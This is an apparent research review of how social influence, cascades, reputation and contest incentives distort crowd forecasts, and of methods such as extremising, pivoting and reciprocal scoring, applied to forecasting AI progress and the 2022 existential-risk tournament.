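When people can see one another's answers, the answers usually move closer together. The crowd then looks more certain, and sometimes it is also more accurate. Researchers have tested this with factual estimates, pop songs and comments on a news site.

### Estimates revised after seeing others'

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 Zurich students, seated in cubicles in sessions of 12, answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. Between rounds, they saw the group's mean for two questions, every individual answer for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two. An estimate within 10 per cent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss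 francs, and worse estimates earned less or nothing. Students earned nothing for agreeing with each other, so their only financial reason to copy others was that the others might know better.

When the students could see other answers, the spread of estimates fell sharply but the group's error hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range. One measure of this is the number of estimates above the truth or the number below it, whichever is smaller. It is at most six in a group of 12, and zero if everybody is wrong in the same direction. It was about one lower in the groups that saw other answers. Students in those groups also became more confident than students who did not see them. Anyone who judged the groups by their agreement or confidence would have trusted them more after five rounds, even though their error had hardly changed.

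Individual students did improve, however. The squared error of a mean equals the average individual squared error minus the variance, so if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual squared error must fall too. Becker (2018), a dissertation on social influence in crowds, cites a 2011 re-analysis by Farrell that confirmed this from the Zurich data. Looking at the published median is therefore sensible for someone who wants a decent forecast of her own, but her revised forecast won't necessarily improve the median.

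These groups were small, and some of their guesses were far off. Switzerland's true population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the mean of the first estimates was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the group's error using logarithms of the estimates, which amounts to using the geometric mean. Extreme guesses affect the geometric mean far less, and here it was 132. Students in the "mean" condition, however, saw the inflated ordinary mean. The geometric mean started below the truth on all six questions, so seeing the inflated number tended to move it in the right direction. The researchers suggest that this is why the group's error fell slightly, so the small improvement looks like a coincidence of the questions used.

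### Why another experiment found an improvement

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, ran a larger experiment online, with groups of 40. People estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, then revised their answers twice. In 13 groups, each person saw the mean answer of four neighbours. In another 13, one central person saw the mean of the other 39 answers, and the others saw only that person's answer. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

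In the groups without a central figure, the error of the mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers, with declines in 12 of the 13 groups. In the control groups it went from 0.69 to 0.68. The gain was modest, about a tenth, but the spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55 at the same time, so losing diversity did not stop the crowd from improving.

The improvement came from less accurate people revising their answers more than accurate people did. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people answer 100, 120 and 170, for a mean of 130. If they all move halfway towards the mean, their answers become 115, 125 and 150, and the mean is still 130. But if the first person doesn't move and the other two move halfway, the answers become 100, 125 and 150, and the mean drops to 125. Becker and colleagues found that, among people equally far from their neighbours' average, those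 with larger errors tended to revise more, although the correlation was only 0.25.

In groups with a central figure, the result depended on that person's first answer. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. Choosing a better central figure wouldn't have helped much here, because a person's accuracy on one question barely predicted their accuracy on another (the average correlations were 0.04 and 0.03). Superforecasters are selected because their past accuracy does predict their later accuracy to some extent, so a forecasting group that defers to one of them is probably taking less risk.

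Network structure does not seem to explain why the two experiments disagree, because the Zurich students also had no central figure. Everybody saw either the mean or all the answers. Becker's dissertation attributes the disagreement to a lack of statistical power. When he calibrated a model of influence with data from earlier experiments, it indicated that the Zurich study was too small to detect the expected improvement. The studies also scored different averages, since Becker and colleagues used the ordinary mean and the median, while Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean.

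The spread of the first estimates also matters. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups in which influence was evenly shared had the smaller error when first estimates were roughly symmetrical, but groups with concentrated influence did better when a few estimates were enormous. A few absurd answers can badly distort a plain mean, and a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have given one of them. Forecasts of distant AI milestones also include a few enormous values. If the organiser publishes a median, however, these values have little effect, so the finding does not justify letting one person lead a timelines panel.

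All these experiments used questions on which people's errors were scattered. On some other questions, nearly everyone is inclined to make the same mistake. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested groups on questions with one compelling wrong answer and found that groups whose members exchanged answers could easily settle on it. Dietrich and Spiekermann would call these difficult problems. Exchanging answers without reasons does little to make them easier, because nobody learns why the compelling answer is wrong.

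### Votes that display a running total

Matters of taste have no true answer to check a vote against, but researchers can run the same vote several times and see whether the same things win. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to hear, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero.

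In all eight worlds, downloads were distributed more unequally across songs than they were among people who chose without seeing the download counts. Which songs became hits also varied more between worlds than between random groups of these independent choosers. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of placing them randomly in a grid. The researchers used a song's popularity among the independent choosers as a measure of its quality. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

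A single early vote can influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave new comments on a social news site one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote, and followed about 100,000 comments over five months. An added up-vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final scores by 25 per cent on average. Added down-votes had no such lasting effect, since other readers tended to correct them. The size of the effect varied with the topic, and part of it came from more people voting, so not all of it reflects readers changing their minds. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a summary on his own website, Taylor describes the result as "path dependence", meaning that a comment's final score depends on its early votes.

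The asymmetry between up-votes and down-votes may be peculiar to that site. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports two similar experiments on social media. A random up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11 per cent but did not raise those of comments, while a random down-vote lowered the scores of posts by 5 per cent and comments by 37 per cent. Early votes affected final scores in both studies, but the results give little basis for predicting how large the effect would be on another site, or whether up-votes or down-votes would have the stronger effect.

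In any open vote that shows its running total, later voters have seen the earlier votes, so the total may reflect far fewer independent judgements than the number of votes. Influence may also have magnified a small difference in quality into a large lead. The very top and bottom of a long list are most likely to stay the same if the vote is rerun, but the order in the middle deserves little trust. Sorting by score, as Metaculus partly does on its front page, makes these problems worse.

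*Meta*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site with a good deal of AI safety writing, applied the first-vote experiment to the site's own voting system. Its author had once opposed scoring comments at all but had largely come round after seeing how well it worked there. That is fair, since a biased filter may still be better than none. But a site could easily hide scores until a reader has voted and randomise the order of new items. To find out how much of a ranking was luck, an organiser could also split the voters into separate groups, as Salganik and colleagues did, and check whether the groups produced the same winners.

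### Information cascades

Even when it is rational for each person to follow others, the crowd can reach the wrong answer. Two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed how. Suppose chatbot B is better at mathematics than chatbot A, but voters start out thinking either is equally likely to be better. Each voter runs a private test that favours the better chatbot with probability 2/3. People vote in turn, and each sees the earlier votes but not the test results behind them.

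1. The first voter's test happens to favour A, so she votes for A.
2. The second voter's test also favours A, and he votes for A. If it had favoured B, it would have cancelled out the first vote, and he would have been free to follow his own test.
3. The third voter's test favours B. The two votes so far tell her about two tests for A, which make the odds 4 to 1 that A is better. Her own test halves the odds to 2 to 1. They still favour A, so she votes for A against her own evidence.
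4. The fourth voter realises that the third would have voted for A whatever her test showed, so her vote tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and he votes for A too, as does everyone after him.

The chance that the first two tests both favour the worse chatbot is 1/9, and the chance that both favour the better one is 4/9. Otherwise the first two votes cancel out and the process starts again. A cascade is therefore right 80 per cent of the time, however many people vote. A majority of five independent voters would be right about as often, 79 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

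The 80 per cent limit here has a different cause from the one in Dietrich and List's model of jurors who share evidence. In that model, the public evidence was sometimes misleading and the jurors had nothing better. In a cascade, the voters together have enough private evidence to find the right answer, but their votes stop revealing it after the first few. This makes cascades fragile. Even after a thousand votes for A, the consensus rests on only two tests. If somebody publishes another test that favours B, a voter whose own test also favours B has two tests on each side and no reason to follow the crowd.

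Anderson and Holt tested the idea in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They filled one urn with two balls of one colour and one of another, filled a second urn with the reverse mixture, and secretly chose one of the urns at random. Each participant privately drew a ball, put it back, and then publicly guessed which urn it came from, earning money for a correct guess. The odds are the same as in the chatbot example. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to ignore one's own draw, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

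The participants knew exactly how informative each draw was, and the only evidence they could have shared was the colour of a ball. Real forecasters don't know exactly how informative other people's evidence is, but they can discuss it. They also usually give probabilities, which reveal more than votes. If the third voter, whose test favoured B, could report a probability, she would say 67 per cent for A. She would have said 89 per cent if her test had favoured A, so the fourth voter could work out which result she had seen. The model therefore gives no reason to expect strict cascades on a platform where people publish detailed forecasts with reasons. They are more plausible where people make a coarse choice in public, such as which research area to enter or which model to adopt.

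### Reputation

An expert with a career to protect may care more about appearing competent than about being right. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers whose employers judge them partly by whether they agree with other managers. The model depends on the assumption that good managers see the same real evidence, while bad ones see unrelated noise. Agreement is then a sign of skill, and when a good manager is wrong, others are usually wrong too.

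In a simple example, an employer assumes that two experts' forecasts are honest. Each expert is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Skilled experts all see the same evidence, which is right 80 per cent of the time, while each unskilled expert's forecast is effectively a coin toss. If both experts are wrong, the chance that a given expert is skilled drops from 50 to 46 per cent. If only one is wrong, that expert's chance of being skilled drops to 13 per cent. Being right alone doesn't make up for this, because it raises the chance only to 53 per cent, compared with 65 per cent when both are right.

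If an expert's evidence contradicts her colleague's forecast, the two are equally likely to be right. If she repeats his forecast, she can expect her employer to put the chance that she is skilled at about 56 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent if she reports her own evidence. Disagreeing helps her reputation only when he turns out to be wrong, and then only slightly (53 per cent, against 46 if she had agreed). An employer who suspected copying would give less credit for agreement but would still have trouble telling a copied forecast from an honest one. The effect disappears if skilled people's errors are independent, because a lone mistake is then no more informative about skill than a shared one. But well-informed AI forecasters read many of the same reports, so the assumption that they tend to be wrong together is quite realistic.

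### Contests

A prize for the best forecast can have the opposite effect. Suppose ten people enter a contest with one yes-or-no question and a $1,000 prize for the lowest Brier score, split equally in a tie. They all believe the event has a 70 per cent chance. If they all forecast 70 per cent, they tie and receive $100 each.

If one of them reports 90 per cent instead and the event happens, she scores 0.01 against everyone else's 0.09 and takes the whole prize. Her expected winnings rise from $100 to $700, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, because only the best score wins money. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but this does not necessarily give them the best chance of beating nine other people.

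The others can reason in the same way, so honest reporting is not stable. In one stable arrangement, all ten people lie, with seven reporting 100 per cent and three reporting zero. Each can expect $100, and nobody can do better by changing only her own report. The mean of their reports is still 70 per cent, but the median is 100 per cent, so an organiser who published the median would be reporting a certainty that none of them held.

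Adding more questions weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. With ten independent questions of this kind and nine honest rivals, a contestant who reports 80 per cent on each wins outright if at least eight of the events happen, which has a probability of 38 per cent. Honest reporting would give her a tenth of the prize. A contestant who is already ahead has the opposite incentive, because her closest rival can't overtake her if she copies his remaining forecasts.

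Contest incentives can even improve a crowd's mean forecast. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer argued this in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), using a model in which each forecaster has both shared and private information. Contestants are unlikely to win by agreeing with everyone else, so they give more weight to their private information than honest forecasters would. The mean of honest forecasts relies too much on shared information, and this exaggeration partly offsets that. In the earlier example, honest forecasters gave half the weight to a report whose predicted date was ten years too late, so their mean was five years too late. If a contest led them to give the report a quarter of the weight, the mean would be only two and a half years too late. Individual forecasts would be worse on average, and in a small crowd too much exaggeration could also make the mean worse.

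*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* compared rewards for a person's own accuracy with rewards for the group's. People rewarded for their own accuracy conformed more, and the group's answer was worse. This fits the Zurich results, because moving towards the others usually improves a person's own estimate. A prize that goes only to the winner gives people less reason to conform, because a good estimate that everybody else has also given earns very little.

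### Who faces which pressure

In a paid tournament that displays the current median forecast, contestants have a reason to move towards it. If only the top few win money, they also have a reason to move away from it. The experiments above measured the first effect in students and online volunteers. The second follows from how the prizes are awarded, and its size in AI tournaments has to be inferred. It should be smallest where an organiser pays everyone in proportion to a proper score over many questions. Prediction markets differ because a trader who knows that a price is wrong makes money by trading against it, without having to beat anyone's score.

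Public experts also seem likely to feel pressure both to fit in and to stand out. A well-known researcher could damage her reputation by being wrong alone about when human-level AI will arrive, and Scharfstein and Stein's model predicts that she will stay near her colleagues' forecasts. An unknown commentator has little reputation to lose and might become famous for one extreme forecast that came true, which puts him in much the same position as a contestant. Both conclusions are inferences from models of other professions. They also assume that someone will eventually check the forecasts, but for milestones decades away, experts will be rewarded for fitting in or standing out long before anyone knows whether they were right.

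Employees of AI laboratories may feel even stronger pressure to agree with colleagues, because the people who judge their competence work in the same building and see the same internal results. Many also have a financial interest in how capable the public thinks their employer's models are. But they may know things that outsiders don't, and an anonymous survey would let them share that knowledge without risking a promotion. These points are also inferences, because none of the experiments described here tested employees of AI companies.

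Anonymous voters have no career or prize at stake, so the remaining concern is the influence of other people's votes. Muchnik and colleagues measured this influence directly, on real users who did not know they were in an experiment. Their findings apply most readily to upvotes on forums. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names and other people's votes until a visitor chooses, which should block most of this influence, although a visitor who recognises a highly ranked model by its style could still be swayed by its reputation.

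## Methods that try to correct for shared error

Hiding other people's answers prevents copying, but it does not remove errors people share because they read the same reports. Some proposed remedies use each person's track record. Others ask everyone an extra question, usually how they think the rest of the crowd will answer.

### Choosing judges by their record

Superforecaster selection keeps only the people with the best past scores. This is expensive because, as *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) points out, finding them requires thousands of forecasters to answer hundreds of questions. The people selected do seem to forecast better. In an experiment in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), 17 superforecasters and 423 online participants forecast the same ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. Both groups could win prizes for the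 best Brier scores. The median superforecaster's error was about a third of a standard deviation lower. But the superforecasters were also paid a basic fee five times as high and spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, against 41 for the others, so part of their advantage may have come from greater effort.

A person who always agrees with an accurate crowd will score well individually but contribute nothing to the crowd. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure a judge's contribution by how much worse the crowd's score would have been without her.

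Budescu and Chen measure each person's contribution by comparing the crowd's score with and without that person. They drop everyone whose average contribution is negative and weight the rest by their contributions. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and it happens. Their mean is 0.7, which has a Brier score of 0.09. Without the third person, the mean would have been 0.6 and the score 0.16, so she improved the score by 0.07. Without one of the others, the mean would have been 0.75 and the score 0.06, so each of them made the crowd's forecast slightly worse. Over many questions, the highest contributions come from people who are right when most others are wrong.

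Budescu and Chen tested contribution weighting on 104 yes-or-no questions about current events, using 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten. On their scale, a perfect record scores 100 and answering 0.5 to everything scores 75. The plain mean scored 83.7 and the contribution-weighted mean 88.3, which closes 28 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Weighting people by their own past scores gave only 77.4. Budescu and Chen argue that individual scores are a poor way to tell forecasters apart because nearly everyone does well on some questions and badly on others. That explains why such weights would add little, but not why the result was worse than the plain mean. Volunteers also picked their own questions, so some of the good scores may have reflected easy choices.

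The contribution weights still beat the plain mean on 90 later questions (87.9 against 83.6), but they did worse on the economics questions in that set (78.6 against 83.7). Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the weights to a multiyear geopolitical tournament.

Budescu and Chen ran a harder test on professional economists, using the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, in which giving every outcome the same probability would score 57.2. For inflation, the plain mean scored 57.9 and the weighted mean 61.0. For economic growth, both scored below 57.2, so the forecasts contained little knowledge that any weighting could use. Expertise also transferred poorly, as 41 per cent of the forecasters improved the crowd's forecast of one quantity and worsened its forecast of the other, although both describe the same economy nine months ahead. A record of forecasting benchmark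 scores probably won't identify who is right about distant AI milestones, and people's short-run accuracy has so far not been related to their long-run views.

### Extremising

Extremising moves a pooled probability away from one half, usually by raising the odds to some power. A probability of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3. Squaring those odds gives 49 to 9, or a probability of about 0.84.

Suppose two forecasters start at even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that favours an event by 7 to 3. Each forecasts 0.70, so their average is also 0.70. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds and forecast 0.84, which is the same as squaring the odds of the average. If the two forecasters had found the same piece of evidence, 0.70 would have been right and 0.84 would be overconfident. Squaring the odds here improves the expected Brier score by 0.02 when the evidence is separate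 and worsens it by the same amount when it is shared.

The right power depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If ten people each had a separate piece of evidence, the tenth power would be justified, which would turn 0.70 into more than 0.999. No change would be justified if they had all read the same report. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, base the correction on the overlap in forecasters' information. An organiser who can't measure the overlap can look for the power that would have scored best on resolved questions. But a power that suited a geopolitical tournament may be too high for people forecasting AI who follow the same few benchmark charts.

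Extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose an event has an initial probability of 10 per cent, and two people with separate evidence each raise their estimate to 30 per cent. Their combined evidence would justify about 62 per cent, but squaring the odds of their average lowers it to 16 per cent, because squaring moves any probability below one half closer to zero. For dramatic claims about AI, which usually start out improbable, the correction should therefore push away from the starting probability instead of from one half, though forecasters often disagree about what that starting probability is.

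### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked a group whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes. Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because the two sides were about equally confident.

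The researchers had also asked everyone to predict how others would vote. People who voted yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who voted no expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore received a larger share of the votes than people had predicted, which is why the method chooses it.

To see why this works, suppose 90 per cent of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 per cent would if it weren't. Respondents know both figures, start out thinking the two cases equally likely, and treat their own hunches as evidence. A yes voter then puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60 per cent and predicts that 78 per cent will vote yes. A no voter puts the chance at 20 per cent and predicts 66 per cent. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60 per cent actually vote yes, but the average prediction is 73 per cent. Every prediction falls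 between the two possible results, 60 and 90 per cent, so in a large crowd the correct answer always gets a larger share of the vote than predicted.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for questions on state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which left the method little room to differ from the majority vote.

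Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals whether paintings would sell for more than $30,000. For a $100,000 painting, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of choosing the higher range, but the panel's majority was right only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and sensibly allowed for it, so in the vote that same fact was counted once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to place a painting above $30,000 from 50 per cent to about 25.

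This method can pick out the answer of a minority with better evidence, but it can't make up for evidence that nobody has. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer may be wrong if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest wording a question about global warming to ask what is more likely "given current evidence". The method would not have helped the economic advisers in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, who all read the same reassuring data in 2007, because no minority among them was better informed.

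The method also depends on honest predictions, since a voter can make her favourite look surprisingly popular by predicting few votes for it. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original algorithm assumes people don't vote strategically. The method is also hard to apply directly to rankings, because people would have to predict how often others will give each possible order, and ten chatbots can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) avoids this by asking voters to predict only a top choice or a single ranking.

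### Pivoting

Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (2019), applied a similar idea to numerical estimates. Each judge gives an estimate and predicts the average of the other judges' estimates. The difference between the average estimate and the average prediction helps to show how much shared information has biased the crowd's estimate.

Suppose every judge gives equal weight to a public report and to a private signal that is right on average. If the true value is 10 and the reported value is 20, the mean of the judges' estimates is 15.

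When a judge predicts the others' average, she knows that half of it will come from the report's 20 and half from their private signals, which she hasn't seen. Her best guess for those signals is her own estimate of the truth, which is 15 for the average judge. The mean prediction is therefore ½ × 20 + ½ × 15 = 17.5.

The prediction of 17.5 is 2.5 higher than the crowd's mean of 15, and the mean is 5 higher than the true value of 10. Moving the mean away from the prediction by twice the difference between them gives 15 − 2 × 2.5 = 10. This is the same as three times the mean minus twice the prediction, or 45 − 35.

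The multiplier of two is exact here only because private signals get half the weight. If every judge has a private signal and gives it weight w, the gap is w times the crowd's error, so the correct multiplier is 1/w, or four if private signals get a quarter of the weight. An organiser doesn't know w. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the "minimal pivot", moves the mean by one gap, which gives 12.5 in the example. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposed moving it by two. Since w can't be more than 1, the crowd's error is at least as large as the gap. Moving by two gaps therefore overshoots the truth by at most one gap, which leaves the estimate no further from the truth than the mean was. Rilling proved that, in a large crowd that fits this model, two is the largest multiplier that never gives a larger expected squared error than the mean.

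He compared the methods on data from twelve experiments. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in six of them, each in its own units.

| Experiment | Plain mean | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Biased coins, informed judges saw different flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Biased coins, informed judges saw the same flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
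| College basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| College basketball, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |

Neutral pivoting beat the plain mean in all twelve experiments. But basketball was the only subject that involved forecasting real events, and there the improvement was at most 3 per cent. The other experiments asked about calories, prices, coins and trivia, where some participants could know more than others.

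In the coin experiments, the informed judges in the fourth row of the table had all seen the same extra flips, so any bad luck in those flips affected all of them. Pivoting treats this shared information as independent evidence and moves the estimate further towards it. Employees of one AI laboratory who have seen the same internal results are in a similar position. Pivoting is also less effective for probabilities near 0 or 1, since Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped most for coins whose chance of heads was close to one half.

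Pivoting also magnifies mistakes about what other people think. If the judges in the example had predicted 18.5 instead of 17.5, the neutral pivot would have given 8. On a platform that displays the crowd's current forecast, people can answer the extra question by copying that forecast. The gap then disappears, so pivoting leaves the shared error uncorrected.

Another method, the "surprising overshoot", is less sensitive to a few extreme predictions. It counts how many judges predict a higher average than the crowd's actual one. If 80 per cent do, shared information has probably pulled the crowd's answers upwards, so the method uses the 20th percentile of those answers as its estimate. Rilling found that this method had the lowest error in four of the twelve experiments, and neutral pivoting had the lowest in the other eight.

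### Paying people when there is no answer key

All these methods need people to answer carefully, and organisers often encourage this by paying for accuracy. They can't do that for a question that will resolve in 2100, or for one about what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec devised before the surprisingly popular method, rewards people for accurately predicting other people's answers and for giving answers that are more common than predicted. In the Philadelphia example, "no" gets about 1.5 times its predicted share of votes and "yes" about 0.8 times. The score for an answer is the logarithm of that ratio, so it is positive for people who voted "no" and negative for those who voted "yes".

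A yes voter still does best by voting yes, because she doesn't know that she is wrong. She expects 78 per cent of people to vote yes but expects the crowd to predict only about 75 per cent, since the no voters will predict less. She therefore expects "yes" to be the surprisingly common answer. This holds as long as she thinks others are answering honestly. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the scheme makes answers to online surveys more honest, but paying people to be honest won't correct a mistake they sincerely share.

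Reciprocal scoring is simpler. An organiser divides good forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects that group to work hard and get close to the truth, she should try to do the same.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the obvious weakness with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Three forecasters win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without thinking, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues argue that the low-effort answers are no longer stable if everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the work and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

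That deals with laziness, but careful people can still have good reason to agree on something false. In the pivoting example, the true value is 10, the public report gives 20, and the judges' honest estimates average 15. If reciprocal scoring pays the judges to predict one another's honest estimates, their forecasts will average 17.5. If they realise that everyone is doing this, their forecasts will average 18.75, and further rounds of the same reasoning will move the average towards 20. The payment increases the weight on shared information, which was already too high. A judge who also cares about the truth will stop short of 20, but the payment still gives her a reason to move towards it.

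Karger and colleagues' formal model doesn't have this problem because it contains no public signal, only an independent, unbiased one for each forecaster. On private information, they note that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent, so a forecaster should expect the other team to know about it. But a person who found it would also have to persuade enough teammates to shift the median.

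Their experiment gave encouraging results on short-run questions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 participants to receive prizes for Brier scores, prizes for reciprocal scores, or prizes by lottery. On the main measure, the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group, and both beat the lottery group. The Brier group did slightly better on a measure that used people's full range of estimates. However, the reciprocal group was rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters who were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people forecast well when they try to match experts who have an incentive to be accurate, but it didn't test what happens when neither group will be scored against real outcomes.

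In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' estimates converged, and the researchers consider the resulting recommendations sound in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of their accuracy because the prize rewarded agreement.

### Private answers, then discussion

The Delphi procedure is meant to give a panel the benefit of discussion without letting the most senior person decide the answer. Members first answer alone. An organiser then shows everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and members revise their answers in private. This may go on for several rounds.

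In principle, such an exchange can reveal the private signals that pivoting has to infer. If nine judges from the pivoting example told one another their private signals, they could average those nine signals with the public report and get about 11 instead of 15. In practice, people rarely know which part of their opinion is private.

Experiments offer modest support for sharing information first. Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, note that most tests have found no dramatic advantage for groups that do so, although idealised examples suggest there should be one. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that, on questions with a tempting wrong answer, people who first admitted they were unsure learned more from the group than people who were confidently wrong. A Delphi panel should therefore probably let its members answer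 "I don't know" in the first round. Anonymity should reduce the reputational pressure to agree, although a summary that leads with the median may still draw people towards it.

Keeping the first answers takes little effort. If the question later resolves, the organiser can use them to check whether discussion improved the median or only narrowed the spread.

### Using these methods on AI questions

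Organisers already use superforecasters on AI questions, including in the LEAP panel. The evidence above for the other methods comes from questions about trivia, prices, sport, economics and current affairs, and none of the experiments asked about AI. How well these methods would work for AI depends on the kind of question.

Contribution weights and extremising both need resolved questions. Questions about benchmark scores and model releases can provide these, so an organiser could fit the weights, or the power for extremising, on one year's questions and test them on the next year's. This test would provide little evidence about how well either method works for HLMI forecasts, because no question of that kind has resolved.

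The surprisingly popular method needs a minority who know something the majority doesn't. It could suit a question about the present, such as whether a model's training data included the answers to a well-known benchmark. A few people might have seen direct evidence while most others guessed from the model's score. The method is much less promising for predicting the arrival of HLMI, since there may be no informed minority.

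Pivoting would be easy to try. A survey of AI researchers could ask each respondent to predict the others' average answer, as long as respondents have not just seen a published result they could copy. Because the method uses means, the organizers would have to limit extreme answers or work on a logarithmic scale. They should first try it on questions that resolve within a year, so they can check whether the corrected estimate was closer to the outcome than the original.

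*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range risks, where ordinary scoring is hardest. Shared information is also likely to be most dangerous there, because forecasters who have to guess what others will say about AI in 2100 can all turn to the same well-known estimates. Organizers could guard against this by mixing in short-run questions that will resolve and paying for accuracy on those, without revealing beforehand which questions count. This wouldn't work for very distant questions, since everyone can tell that they won't resolve in time.

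A Delphi panel on AI would need members who know different things. An organiser could randomly assign similar experts to panels that discuss and panels that don't, give both the same year-ahead questions, and compare their scores. If discussion improved accuracy, that would be some reason to use it for longer-range questions too, though the experts' knowledge may not help them forecast that far ahead.

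## Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

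### Averaging in the 2022 tournament

The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, measures accuracy in standard deviations. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

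Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, were harder to beat, and individual forecasters beat neither. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

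Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the progress that occurred on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
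| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these figures give Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

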